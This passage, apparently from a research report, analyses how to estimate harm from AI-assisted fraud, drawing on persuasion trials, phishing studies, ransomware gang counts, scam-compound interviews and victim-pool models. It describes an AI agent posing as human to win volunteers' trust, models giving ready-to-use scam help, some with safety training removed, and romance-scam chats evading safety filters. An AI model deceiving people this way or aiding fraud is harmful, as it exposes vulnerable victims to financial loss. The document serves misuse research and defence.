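In romance baiting, a scammer builds trust over weeks by befriending or courting someone online, then steers them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

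The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners 18%, which fits 10 and 4 people out of 22. The intervals are 27–65% and 7–39%. Because every volunteer dealt with both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many gave in to only one of them, which the paper does not report. If the four who gave in to the human also gave in to the AI agent, six people gave in only to the AI agent and none only to the human. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If the two groups did not overlap, the split was ten to four, and the chance figure rises to about 18%.

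The comparison has other weaknesses. The two partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, and some people may have wanted one more than the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they were probably less skilled than experienced scammers. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end, which the researchers attribute to reasons unrelated to the study. However, an operator would count people who stop replying as failed attempts.

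The trial also did not test the first or last stage of a real scam. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets never answer the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Insiders told the researchers that scam organisations hand the investment stage to senior staff. AI could therefore improve the trust-building while senior staff still handle the final stage.

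*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 chatted with professional fundraisers, and 341 had a conversation on an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated conversations, the AI conversations raised the average donation by 21 pence (interval 17 to 26) and the fundraiser conversations by 7 pence (1.5 to 12).

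AI was thus about three times as effective, but tripling the success rate in a harm estimate would be wrong. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the fundraisers. Those who gave also gave 13 pence more on average. In the harm formula, the increase in the share who gave belongs in the success rate, and the increase in the amount given belongs in the loss per success. Putting the whole effect into the success rate and also raising the loss would count part of it twice.

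In a related experiment on political opinions, the same researchers restricted the AI system to messages of human length, sent at human speed, and it did no better than coached expert debaters. They link its usual advantage to the amount of information it can put into a conversation. An AI romance scammer has to pass as human, so it cannot send 300 words within a second. But the agent in the romance-baiting trial wrote short messages with delays and still outperformed its human rivals. If that result holds up, something other than the volume of information contributed to its advantage. One volunteer described the AI partner as a very good listener.

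### Graded answers and simulated victims

Human trials are slow and need ethical approval, so many researchers test models without victims. Mai collected 20,088 answers from 14 models to requests for help with romance scams, CEO fraud and identity theft. An AI grader, which the team had checked against human experts, scored each answer from 1 to 6 on actionability, meaning how directly a criminal could use it. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2 and ready-to-use material 4. Of the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more.

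These percentages have a margin of about 0.2 points either way, but they are not success rates. They also average over answers that criminals would not weight equally, because criminals can drop a model that refuses and keep using one that helps. Two of the models had extra training to remove their safety restrictions, and 22.5% of answers from models of this kind scored 4 or more.

An operator may also need only one good answer. The requests came in sets of 12, and if each request had an independent 5.6% chance of producing ready-to-use material, about half of the sets would produce some. The true share is probably lower because the useful answers cluster in certain models, but it is still likely well above 5.6%. A model can score low because it is unwilling to help or because it is unable to, so low scores are weak evidence of what a willing model could do. The scores are more relevant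 to whether newcomers could plan a fraud at all, which affects the number of operators.

Simulations add a victim, who is also played by a model. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the study of "only pay shipping" scams, Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure had each of ten models play the seller in 120 conversations. The same model played the buyer, who was trusting in some conversations and wary in others. The buyer paid in advance in 61% of the 1,200 conversations.

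That figure combines two rates. The models went along with the scam in 84% of conversations, and when they did, the buyer paid 73% of the time. The second rate is closer to what an operator would experience, since operators can choose a model that cooperates, but it depends heavily on the mix of buyers. Three of the four buyer types paid in 87–92% of these conversations, and the most guarded type paid in 21%. If 95% of buyers were of the guarded type, this rate would be about 24% with the same models.

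Squire does not present the rates as comparable to those for real people. All four buyer types wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery, and their instructions mentioned that they were in a simulation. Since the same model played both sides, a high payment rate could reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Using the same buyer model with every seller model would separate the two.

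Simulations are better suited to comparing models and watching for change. Running all 1,200 conversations cost about $18, so researchers could repeat them for every new model. If the payment rate against the same guarded buyer rose from 20% to 60%, that would be a reason to run a trial with people, but it would not mean that the real-world success rate had tripled.

### From the trial to the field

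Trials differ from real attacks in ways that can raise or lower the measured success rates. The volunteers in the 2024 phishing trial had signed up to receive emails and had given their university and field of study, which made them easier to research and perhaps more willing to click. The university in the larger trial trains its staff regularly and had warned them that a phishing exercise was coming. Czybik and colleagues therefore consider their rates a lower bound, citing another study in which people who had not been warned clicked more often.

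The number of people who saw the messages is also unclear. Only 60 of the 101 participants in the 2024 trial either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the others may never have opened the email. Dividing the roughly 45 clicks by 60 would give a misleading rate of 75%, because clicking was one of the two ways to be counted among the 60.

Spam filters could affect the success rate far more than doubling the click rate would. The German university exempted the trial emails from its filter. When the researchers later ran their emails through the filter, it flagged one of 3,949, which suggests that the wording alone would not have stopped them. Real operators also have to worry about the reputation of their servers and web addresses. In the 2008 experiment, mail servers accepted only a quarter of the spam, and about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers'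 Gmail test accounts reached the inbox. However, Storm sent huge numbers of near-identical messages, so these rates may be a poor guide to AI-written emails that all differ.

The missing payment is harder to correct for. Clicking a link costs nothing, installing an app takes a minute, and the donors gave part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity, so these results don't show how many people would send $5,000 to a stranger. People may become more careful as the amount rises, in which case the trials overstate the success rate for large frauds. No trial has measured how quickly caution increases with the amount, because no ethics board would allow researchers to take people's savings.

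Success rates also depend on the targets, because some people are much more vulnerable than others. Most of the trials used students, university staff or paid survey participants. An attacker who buys a list of previous fraud victims would probably succeed more often than these trials suggest, and one who writes to random addresses would succeed less often. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their conversations about political issues lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to achieve with people who aren't paid to stay.

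Finally, the trials used older models than those available to operators now. Heiding and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates, so it is not evidence about later models. The German trial used small models that ran on a single graphics card. More advanced models may well exceed the 24% click rate of its handwritten emails, which its researchers treat as an upper bound. The person who wrote those emails had only seven minutes for each, and in the donation trial AI clearly outperformed experienced professionals.

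### What a measured rate can bound

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection to capability tests also applies to these trials, because a click rate does not show whether criminals will adopt the tool. They think adoption depends on whether the tool saves criminals money, lets them reach more people, makes the crime easier for beginners and gets past defences. They point to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered slightly to fool a recognition system. Researchers had published thousands of papers on these over a decade, yet in early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of criminals using the main technique to do harm.

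The objection is correct about the total, but a trial can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If a fraud requires a click, its success rate for a given message and group of people cannot be higher than the click rate. When 10.4% of the university's staff clicked, at most 10.4% could have lost money through the link. This limit may not hold for people who had no warning or for better models, so an analyst has to justify applying it in each case.

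A success rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much AI can multiply it. The ransomware model's baseline of 6.4%, for example, can rise at most about sixteenfold.

Within these limits, the uncertainty is mostly about what happens after the click. As a rough illustration, suppose that 10.4% of people click, and that the share of clickers who then lose money is between 0.27%, the share of visitors who tried to buy from the pharmacy in 2008, and 8.3%, the share who ran the postcard program. The success rate would then be between 0.03% and 0.9%, a thirtyfold range. Chance variation in the click rate, from 9.4% to 11.5%, adds a factor of only 1.2. Even rough data on what people do after they click could therefore narrow the estimate far more than a larger email trial would.

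## Counting operators and the attempts each one makes

In a trial, the researchers decide how many messages to send. The German phishing trial would have covered the same 7,741 employees however well or badly the AI system wrote, so its result doesn't show how many criminals would send such emails or how many each would send in a year. Hacking benchmarks don't measure the number of attackers or the attacks each would make either. Both numbers depend on how many people want to commit the crime, know someone who can launder the money and are willing to risk prison.

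A test can help estimate how long an attempt takes, which is one factor in how many attempts each operator makes. If AI halved the work of breaking into a firm, a gang could attack twice as many firms with the same staff. But the gang might choose not to, for fear of attracting the police.

In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues linked the number of gangs and the number of attempts per gang to BountyBench because its tasks resemble the early stages of an attack. They expected greater skill at those stages to go with increases in both numbers, but had no data on the link. Their starting figures for a world without AI do rest partly on crime records, though turning those records into counts took a lot of judgement.

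### From 700 affiliates to ten gangs

Ransomware suppliers rent their software to affiliates, who may be gangs or people working alone. The team estimated the total number of affiliates, then multiplied it by a series of fractions to count only those that fit the scenario.

| Step | Share kept | Number left | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | | 700 | |
| Gangs of about ten people | One-third | 200 (rounded down) | Assumption |
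| Gangs that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 | Share of victims with revenue of $10–50 million |
| Gangs that both steal and lock files | 40% | 32 | One of several conflicting sources |
| Gangs that break in through unpatched software | 29% | About 10 | Survey of victims |

The figure of 700 affiliates is rough. LockBit had 193 affiliates at its peak, so the team assumed 150 for each of the three largest suppliers and 50 for each of five others. In the same derivation, the team estimated that around 80 suppliers were active, but it counted no affiliates for the other 72. If each of those had only five, the total would rise by 360, or about half. But an affiliate that rents from two suppliers may be counted twice.

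The sources for the fourth row disagree. Three security firms found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, while another source found a second form of extortion in only 41%. Murray and colleagues used 40%. Using 90% would have left 21 gangs instead of 10, which is too many for this scenario because the higher figures include gangs that steal files without locking any.

Two of the shares describe attacks, but the team applied them to gangs. The survey behind the last row found that 29% of attacks began with unpatched software. That could mean that 29% of gangs always work this way, or that all 32 gangs do so in 29% of their attacks. The total hardly changes, since 32 gangs making 58 such attempts each make about as many as ten gangs making 200 each. But in the second case, "ten gangs" means the equivalent of ten gangs working this way full-time, and the police would have to arrest all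 32 to stop the attempts.

For the low end of the range, the team assumed that 10% of affiliates are ten-person gangs, that 25% of those attack firms of this size, and that 20% of those both steal and lock files, which leaves one gang. For the high end, it raised these shares to 50%, 50% and 70%, which leaves 40. All three shares are unlikely to be at their extremes together, which makes the range too wide, but keeping the 700 fixed makes it too narrow.

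With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely number of gangs was 12, with a range of about 4 to 58. Confirming a rise from 10 to 12 would be hard even with an excellent count of ransomware gangs, because nobody knows whether the starting figure was 1 or 40.

### How often a gang attacks

Murray and colleagues concluded that money does not limit the number of attempts. Software and equipment cost a gang a few thousand dollars a month, and the supplier takes its share only when a victim pays. Victims are not scarce either, since there are tens of millions of small and mid-sized firms and, by one estimate, a tenth of devices still lack an important security update four months after its release.

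Working time is a tighter limit. The team assumed that half of all attempts fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and the remaining quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days, which the team rounded up to five. If six of the gang's ten members carry out attacks while four handle tools and other support, the gang has 30 working days a week for attacks, enough for six attempts. The team thought ten criminals would not be organised well enough to manage that many, so it halved the number to three a week, or about 150 a year.

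Past attacks provide another way to estimate how many attempts each operator makes. LockBit's 190 affiliates had more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three per affiliate per year. Similar calculations for other periods and suppliers give four to six. Two convicted LockBit members each carried out at least 12 attacks, one over three years and the other over two. Based on these figures, Murray and colleagues used a rate of three to four successful attacks per person per year. With a success rate of about 10%, that implies roughly 35 attempts a year per person, or 350 for a gang of ten.

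This calculation is flawed because, apart from the two convictions, the records give successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole gang. The study's totals of 3,000 people and 700 affiliates imply about four people per affiliate. Three or four successes a year per affiliate is therefore a little under one per person, so a gang of ten would have about eight successes a year and make about 80 attempts. The convictions support a higher figure, but people who attack often are probably more likely to get caught. One of the study's experts noted that eight sellers account for 80% of the offers of access to hacked networks and thought affiliates were probably just as unequal. If so, the convictions are a poor guide to how often other attackers succeed.

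The estimate also depends on the assumed success rate. The team used about 10% here but 6.4% in the final model, and using 6.4% here would have raised the original estimate from 350 attempts a year to nearly 550. Depending on how one handles the two problems, the same records give estimates from 80 to 550 attempts a year.

The team based a third figure on morale, supposing that a gang needs about one paid ransom a month to stay together. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, a gang needs 400 attempts a year to collect 12 payments.

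Murray and colleagues settled on 200, giving most weight to the working-time figure. They set the low end at 75, about a third of that, because they thought their working-time estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. They chose 500 for the high end because it was somewhat above all their other figures. The high end is just under 7 times the low end, compared with 40 times for the number of gangs.

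For the baseline, an analyst could avoid much of this trouble by counting successes directly. Records include successes far more often than attempts, and harm depends on the number of successes, which is attempts multiplied by success rate. In the model, 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate give about 13 successes per gang per year, somewhat more than the eight estimated from the corrected records. The analyst needs to separate attempts from success rate only when adding AI to the model, because AI could raise one without the other.

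### When a scan counts as an attack

The team also found a compilation of statistics that puts the number of ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million. Divided among 3,000 people, that is about 160,000 attempts per person per year, or over 400 a day. The model uses 200 a year for a whole gang, or 20 per person, which is lower by a factor of 8,000.

The larger count probably includes each phishing email, or each automated scan of a computer for weaknesses, as an attempt, while the model includes only attempted break-ins. The 8,000-fold gap almost certainly doesn't mean that criminals were working that much harder than the team thought.

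Either unit can work if the success rate uses the same one. The model's ten gangs have 100 members in total and succeed about 128 times a year. If each member makes 160,000 scans a year, the gangs make 16 million, and the success rate per scan is one in 125,000. Combining the count of scans with the success rate for break-ins would be a mistake. Multiplying 493 million scans by the 6.4% success rate for break-ins and $815,000 per success gives a yearly harm of almost $26 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's economic output.

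An error that large is easy to notice, but smaller ones could go unnoticed, especially with statistics that use a third unit, the victim. Murray and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year. A firm that received one phishing email counts as much in that figure as one that lost all its files.

The unit also affects what a trend means. Suppose AI lets gangs scan ten times as many computers, but they still have time to attempt only 200 break-ins a year. A security company that counts scans would report a tenfold rise in attacks. The number of attempts in the model would not change, though gangs might succeed more often by choosing easier targets.

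### The workforce of the scam compounds

The best-known count for online fraud is of workers. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run compounds where many of the workers are trafficking victims forced to defraud strangers online. Three 2026 reports on United Nations estimates all give the figure 300,000 but differ in what it measures. UN Geneva (2026) summarised a February report from the UN human rights office, which refers to credible estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across the region. In July, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (The Straits Times, 2026) gave a figure of up to 300,000 workers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing* (Shelton, 2026) cited an estimate by the head of the UN migration agency that 300,000 people were caught up in the scam centres, and described them as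 exploited and abused.

The three reports use 300,000 variously as a minimum for one region, a maximum for three countries in it, and an estimate of victims rather than all staff. They may well rely on the same estimate, in which case their agreement adds little support for the figure. UN Human Rights did not count the workers itself. Its survey for *A Wicked Problem* (2026) covered 19 survivors, which can show how recruitment works but not how many people the compounds hold.

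The trend is also unclear. In 2023 the same office cited estimates of at least 120,000 people forced to run scams in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* quotes the office's spokesperson as saying that the scale is hard to estimate because the trade is hidden and official responses have gaps. These earlier figures cover only two countries and only people under coercion, so the increase of about a third, from 220,000 to 300,000, may not reflect real growth. However, the migration agency says that trafficking is rising steeply.

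All these figures also leave out scam centres elsewhere. Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026), in *A World of Deceit*, describe centres in Latin America, Europe and Africa as well as Southeast Asia, including some in prisons, flats and small offices. Police pressure is pushing gangs to move their compounds. According to AsiaOne's *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says* (2026), the UN drugs and crime office found gangs relocating to East Timor, Pacific islands and parts of Africa. If researchers keep counting only in the old places, they will mistake this relocation for a decline.

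The harm formula also counts a group of people working together as one operator. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of a scam company in Myanmar with about 300 staff, of whom 87% contacted strangers and built trust by chat. If all 300,000 people worked in divisions like this one, and each division counted as one operator, there would be 1,000 operators. An analyst could instead count each worker as an operator, provided they also count attempts per worker.

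Suppose each chat worker holds 30 conversations at a time and each lasts two months, which is consistent with the "dozens" of simultaneous conversations over weeks or months that Gressel and colleagues report. Each worker would then hold 180 conversations a year, making about 47,000 per division and 47 million in all. If it takes 100 opening messages to start one conversation, those conversations would require 4.7 billion messages. The romance-baiting trial's compliance rates apply to the 47 million conversations, because its volunteers had already agreed to talk.

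### Which tasks AI has taken over

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader or money launderer. From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily.

Most of this use was copying and pasting. Workers routinely used ChatGPT to polish their wording, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history, and they made brief video calls with a swapped face. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders described each practice. Fewer than 35% described early trials in which AI wrote varied opening messages or helped one worker answer several people at once. Some reports described AI automating the first contact, but no insider described a system that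 handled all of the trust-building or an entire scam.

The routine uses mainly improve the messages and let workers write to people in more languages. They may also save time, but answering several people at once would raise the number of attempts most directly, and that was still at the trial stage. AI therefore probably had a modest effect on volume in these compounds when the interviews took place. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to use AI models through software. AI could quickly become the cheaper option if model prices fall or police raids make compounds more expensive to run.

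The 34-out-of-34 result is strong evidence that ChatGPT use was common, but it does not show that every compound used it. The researchers recruited many of the insiders through charities and survivor networks and interviewed only people who were physically safe, so the survivors among them described compounds they had already left.

In July 2026, AsiaOne reported that advertisements linked to the industry had sought speakers of nine European languages, including German, Polish and Swedish. Gangs would have little reason to look for such people if AI translation had made human language skills worthless. They may need these speakers for phone calls or to check what the AI writes. The UN drugs and crime office expects gangs to adopt AI agents that find and approach victims with less human help, which suggests that such agents were not yet common.

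Fully automating the chat would not increase completed frauds in proportion to the number of conversations, because senior specialists would still have to extract the money. They are part of the remaining 13% of staff, along with managers, technicians and money launderers. If AI multiplied the number of trusting victims by ten, many of the new conversations would end without a theft unless the specialists worked much faster or the syndicate trained more of them.

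Automation would also make the number of workers a misleading measure of volume. A compound that replaced 200 chat workers with software might defraud more people while the UN's count of workers fell. The reported growth in trafficking suggests that AI has not yet replaced many workers. AI could still be having a large effect, since compounds may recruit more workers if a tool makes each one more profitable.

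### New criminals or busier ones

AI can double the number of attempts by doubling the number of operators or by letting existing ones make twice as many. Both give the same total in the formula if nothing else changes, but new operators are likely to be less skilled. In the ransomware model, ten gangs making 200 attempts each succeed about 128 times a year. If the same gangs made 400 attempts each at the same success rate, they would succeed about 256 times. If ten new gangs also made 200 attempts each but succeeded in only 2% of them, the total would be about 168.

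One of the ransomware experts raised a third possibility, that more of the 200 existing ten-person gangs might turn to mid-sized firms or start both stealing and locking files. The scenario would then gain operators without anyone new taking up crime, and some of its extra harm would replace harm elsewhere.

Investigators can group victims' complaints that share a phone number, bank account or web address to help show who is responsible for a rise in complaints. More groups of the usual size would suggest new operators, while larger groups would suggest busier ones. But people who ignore a scam rarely report it, so most complaints come from successful scams. Grouping is also harder when AI words every message differently or an operator keeps changing accounts.

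Counting criminal groups by name can mislead too. After police disrupted LockBit in 2024, the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68, according to data from the security firm Secureworks that Murray and colleagues cite. Many of the people in the added groups may have been former LockBit affiliates working under other names, so the rise may not reflect a wave of new criminals.

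Investigators can instead trace payments, since many cryptocurrency transactions are public and show how much each address receives and when it first received anything. Larger sums at old addresses would suggest that existing criminals are doing more, or taking more from each victim, and many new addresses would suggest newcomers. But addresses are free to create, so an established gang can easily look new, and many gangs can look like one if they use the same money launderer. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime compares the Southeast Asian networks to franchises that share such services. Tracing also misses victims who don't pay, who make up 70% of victims in the ransomware model.

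AI developers can see what people ask their models to do, so they have evidence that police and payment tracers lack. When a developer bans an account for fraud, the account's history may show a beginner asking how a scam works or an experienced gang processing hundreds of chats. But bans reveal only the misuse that the developer detects. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them because friendly messages look harmless one at a time. Developers also cannot see how people use downloadable models on their own computers.

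The number of bans is a poor measure of how many operators there are. One division with 261 chat workers could have 261 accounts, and these would not obviously belong together, since 30 of the 34 insiders mentioned using software that hides a user's location. Bans also increase when a developer looks harder for misuse, even if there is no more of it.

Combining the sources would help more than expanding any one of them. Investigators could then link a banned account to the cryptocurrency address where its owner collects victims' money. If the address had been receiving that money for years before the account opened, the owner was probably already a criminal. If the payments began only after the account opened, the owner may be a newcomer who got started with AI's help. To make that link, AI developers, payment tracers and the police would have to share records that each now holds separately.

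## How many people can be reached, and why harm stops growing with volume

Many of the extra attempts, whether from new operators or busier ones, will reach people whom somebody has already tried to defraud. Some of these people will have no savings left to lose, and those who have ignored a hundred messages will probably ignore the next hundred. The harm formula doesn't account for this. It counts the thousandth message to a person the same as the first, so doubling the attempts always doubles the calculated harm.

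### Counting each person once

Suppose a victim pool contains M people, operators make k attempts on each of them, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A person escapes one attempt with probability 1 − p and, if the attempts are independent, escapes all of them with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The expected number of people who fall victim at least once is therefore

victims = M × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

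For a pool of 1,000,000 people and a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the formula gives about 9,955 victims after ten attempts on each person, almost the same as the 10,000 from simple multiplication. After 1,000 attempts on each person, multiplication gives 1,000,000 victims, which is the whole pool. The formula gives about 632,000, because many people fall for the scam more than once and 37% never do.

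Now suppose the scam has a 2% success rate among 5% of the pool and never works on the other 95%. The average success rate is still 0.1%.

| Attempts on each person | Simple product | Everyone equally vulnerable | Only 5% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 9,955 | about 9,150 |
| 100 | 100,000 | about 95,200 | about 43,400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 632,000 | 50,000 |

The last two columns differ by 8% at ten attempts and by a factor of more than 12 at 1,000. An average success rate therefore does not determine the number of victims at high volume. A trial that sends each participant one or two messages measures only the average, so it cannot show which column applies.

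The effect of AI also depends on whether the pool is equal or unequal. If AI doubled the attempts from 100 to 200 per person, the number of victims would rise by 90% in the equal pool but by only 13% in the unequal one, where most of the vulnerable people would already have paid after the first 100 attempts. Doubling the success rate instead would also raise the number of victims in the unequal pool by about 13%.

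### Eight emails to 14,733 employees

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) provides data for checking the formula. Over 15 months, a company sent eight different simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, who clicked on 5.67% of them. Multiplying by eight suggests that 45% of the staff would click at least once. The formula gives 37% if everyone is equally vulnerable, and the actual figure was 32%.

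The drop from 45% to 37% comes from counting each person once, and the further drop to 32% suggests that some people were more vulnerable than others. Some of that difference in vulnerability came from the experiment, which showed two-thirds of the staff a warning above the emails. The third who saw no warning made 3,964 of the 6,680 clicks. Applying the formula separately to the three groups (no warning, short warning, detailed warning) gives 35%. The remaining gap of about three percentage points comes from other differences between people and anything they learned during the experiment.

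Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to separate lasting differences between people from the effects of experience. They studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university with 19,341 staff. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. The researchers attribute most of the repeat clicking to lasting differences. They estimate that the click itself, together with the training page it opened, raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. An effect at the upper end would account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups, so lasting differences explain most of the gap only if the effect is towards the lower end.

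Across that whole range, failing once did not make the average employee more careful. These clicks cost the employees nothing, though, and losing real money may do more to make people careful.

### Victims who pay again

Harm levels off with the number of victims only if victims stop paying after their first loss. If they remain as vulnerable and still have money, the number of payments keeps growing in proportion to the number of attempts. In the unequal pool, 1,000 attempts on each person would then produce a million payments, 20 from each of the 50,000 vulnerable people, and simple multiplication would give the right total.

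Scammers' own records show that the same victim can pay many times. The US Postal Inspection Service seized the victim databases of four mail scams that ran between 1999 and 2018, two offering psychic readings and two promising lottery or sweepstakes prizes. *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025) found that 62% of the victims had paid more than once. *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, which funded the research, reports 11.87 million payments from 1.38 million victims.

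The average victim lost $251, or about $347 million across all victims. First payments were typically just over $20, so an estimate that counted only one payment per person would have been near $30 million. The 8.8% of victims who paid more than 20 times lost an average of $1,771 each and accounted for 62% of the revenue. Their later payments were no larger than their second, but they came closer together. The average gap between the first and second payments was 201 days, and among those who paid most often, the gap between payments eventually shrank to 20 days.

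The databases contain only people who paid, so a success rate cannot be calculated from them. They also do not show whether the most frequent victims were easier to persuade or received more letters. People can repeat a $25 payment many times, while the victim of a fake investment may lose everything at once. The saturation formula therefore suits large frauds better, and simple multiplication may be more accurate for small ones.

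### Who is in the pool

DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, surveyed households whose payments to mail scammers US postal inspectors had intercepted. The 16,903 valid return addresses on the first list included only 2,857 different ones, or about six payments per address. Among the 934 people who answered, those who were lonelier or had less access to emergency money reported being victimised more often.

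The relationship between poverty and fraud appears to be reversed in England and Wales. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that in the year to March 2025, people in households with incomes below £10,400 were less likely to be fraud victims than those in households with £52,000 or more. Both findings can be right, because DeLiema and colleagues compared known victims with one another, while the ONS survey covered the whole population and all kinds of fraud. In 79% of the incidents in the ONS survey, the offender had no contact with the victim. Many of these incidents were misuse of bank accounts or cards, where a victim's trust in strangers hardly matters. An analyst therefore needs a separate victim pool for each type of attack.

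In surveys that count several types of crime, some people will report more than one type by chance. In the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*, between 11% and 25% of respondents reported each of four types of cybercrime, and one in five reported more than one type. If the four types occurred independently at those rates, 17% would report more than one, so this overlap is only weak evidence of unequal vulnerability. The Australian Federal Police and Australian Institute of Criminology's *Scam and fraud victims the most vulnerable as cybercriminals revictimise Australians* reports that 6.6% of victims in the previous year's survey were hit by all four types. This is stronger evidence, because independence at the 2025 rates would give about 0.2%, though part of the excess may come from single incidents that fit more than one category.

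### Operators who share a pool

The k in the formula counts attempts by all operators together. Suppose ten operators each make ten attempts on everyone in the unequal pool, and each victim pays only once. Together they find about 43,400 victims, or 4,340 each. If ten more operators join and work at the same rate, the total rises to about 49,100, but the average per operator falls to 2,460. Multiplying that average by the ten newcomers gives 24,600 extra victims, but the true increase is about 5,750. The first ten operators would have defrauded the rest anyway.

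Operators also share victims on purpose. *Love as Bait*, a review of research on romance scams, describes "sucker lists" of past victims that scammers pass to one another, and recovery scams, in which someone offers to get a victim's lost money back for a fee. ConsumerAffairs reports that the United States has no reliable national figure for how often victims are targeted again.

A good list of targets can add more victims than a large increase in volume. Ten million messages spread evenly over the unequal pool produce about 9,150 victims. If a list identified the 50,000 vulnerable people exactly, sending the same ten million messages only to them would reach each person 200 times and produce about 49,100 victims.

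### How the pool refills and grows

The formula assumes a fixed group of people, but vulnerability changes as people age, lose a job or become lonely. Suppose operators have already defrauded all 50,000 vulnerable people once, and 5,000 more become vulnerable every year. If nobody is defrauded twice, sending more messages would reach the newly vulnerable people sooner, but the number of victims would still settle at about 5,000 a year.

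Some people are vulnerable to a particular scam for only a few weeks. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) analysed 102,054 scam reports from the United States in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*. Impersonation of the tax authority rose sharply between January and April 2025, peaking around the filing deadline, and student loan scams increased from July to September. Someone who would delete a message about unpaid tax in October may believe it in April, so operators can find new victims by changing the story. Ma and colleagues also linked reports that shared phone numbers, email addresses and other infrastructure, and the largest linked group covered all 18 types of scam in their classification.

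AI can enlarge the pool of potential victims by removing language barriers. Heiding and colleagues note that language models write convincing text in many languages at almost no cost. If an operator has already made 100 attempts on everyone in the unequal pool, a second pool of the same size in another language would double the number of victims, while another 100 attempts on the first pool would add only 13%.

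Personalisation can enlarge the victim pool in a way that is much harder to detect. Suppose tailored messages succeed 0.01% of the time against the 950,000 resistant people, instead of never. This adds about 950 victims to the original 9,150 at ten attempts per person, and about 90,000 to the original 50,000 at 1,000 attempts. Yet a trial that sent 10,000 tailored messages to resistant people would have a 37% chance of recording no successes.

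### Why a scammer may want fewer replies

Operators may also choose not to target part of the pool. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, models that choice for scams where the first email costs almost nothing to send but each reply starts a long correspondence. Herley calls a person who replies "viable" if they eventually send money. The others are false positives, who each take up some of the scammer's labour before seeing through the scam or backing out at the last step.

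Let d be the share of people who are viable, G the net gain from a viable person, and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C ÷ (G + C). If 1% of people are viable, G must be more than 99 times C. A scammer who cannot meet that condition needs a way to filter out people who will never pay before pursuing them.

No filter is perfect, so loosening it to admit more viable people also admits more of the others. This is worth doing until the additional false positives cost as much as the additional victims bring in. At that point,

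extra share of viable people ÷ extra share of others = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G).

In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people are viable and the gain is nine times the cost, which makes the right-hand side 11. The scammer's filter ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. At its most profitable setting, the filter admits 34% of viable people and 1.3% of the others, so the scammer never pursues about two-thirds of the people who would have paid.

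Herley argues that the implausible first email, typically about a fortune in Nigeria, is a deliberate filter. On one website that catalogued such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. But Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may copy a familiar format because it takes little effort, while a few better-written emails may make most of the money. This objection weakens Herley's explanation of the emails, but attackers still have a reason to filter wherever conversations take a lot of their time.

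### What cheaper conversation changes

Suppose a conversation costs $20 in labour, a viable person brings in a net $180, and 10,000 people in a pool of a million are viable. If AI makes conversation 11 times cheaper and the gain stays the same, the right-hand side of Herley's equation falls from 11 to 1, so the best filter becomes much looser.

| | $20 per conversation | $1.82 per conversation |
|---|---|---|
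| Viable people pursued | 3,400 | 8,180 |
| Others pursued | about 12,900 | about 180,000 |
| Conversations that end in payment | 21% | 4.3% |
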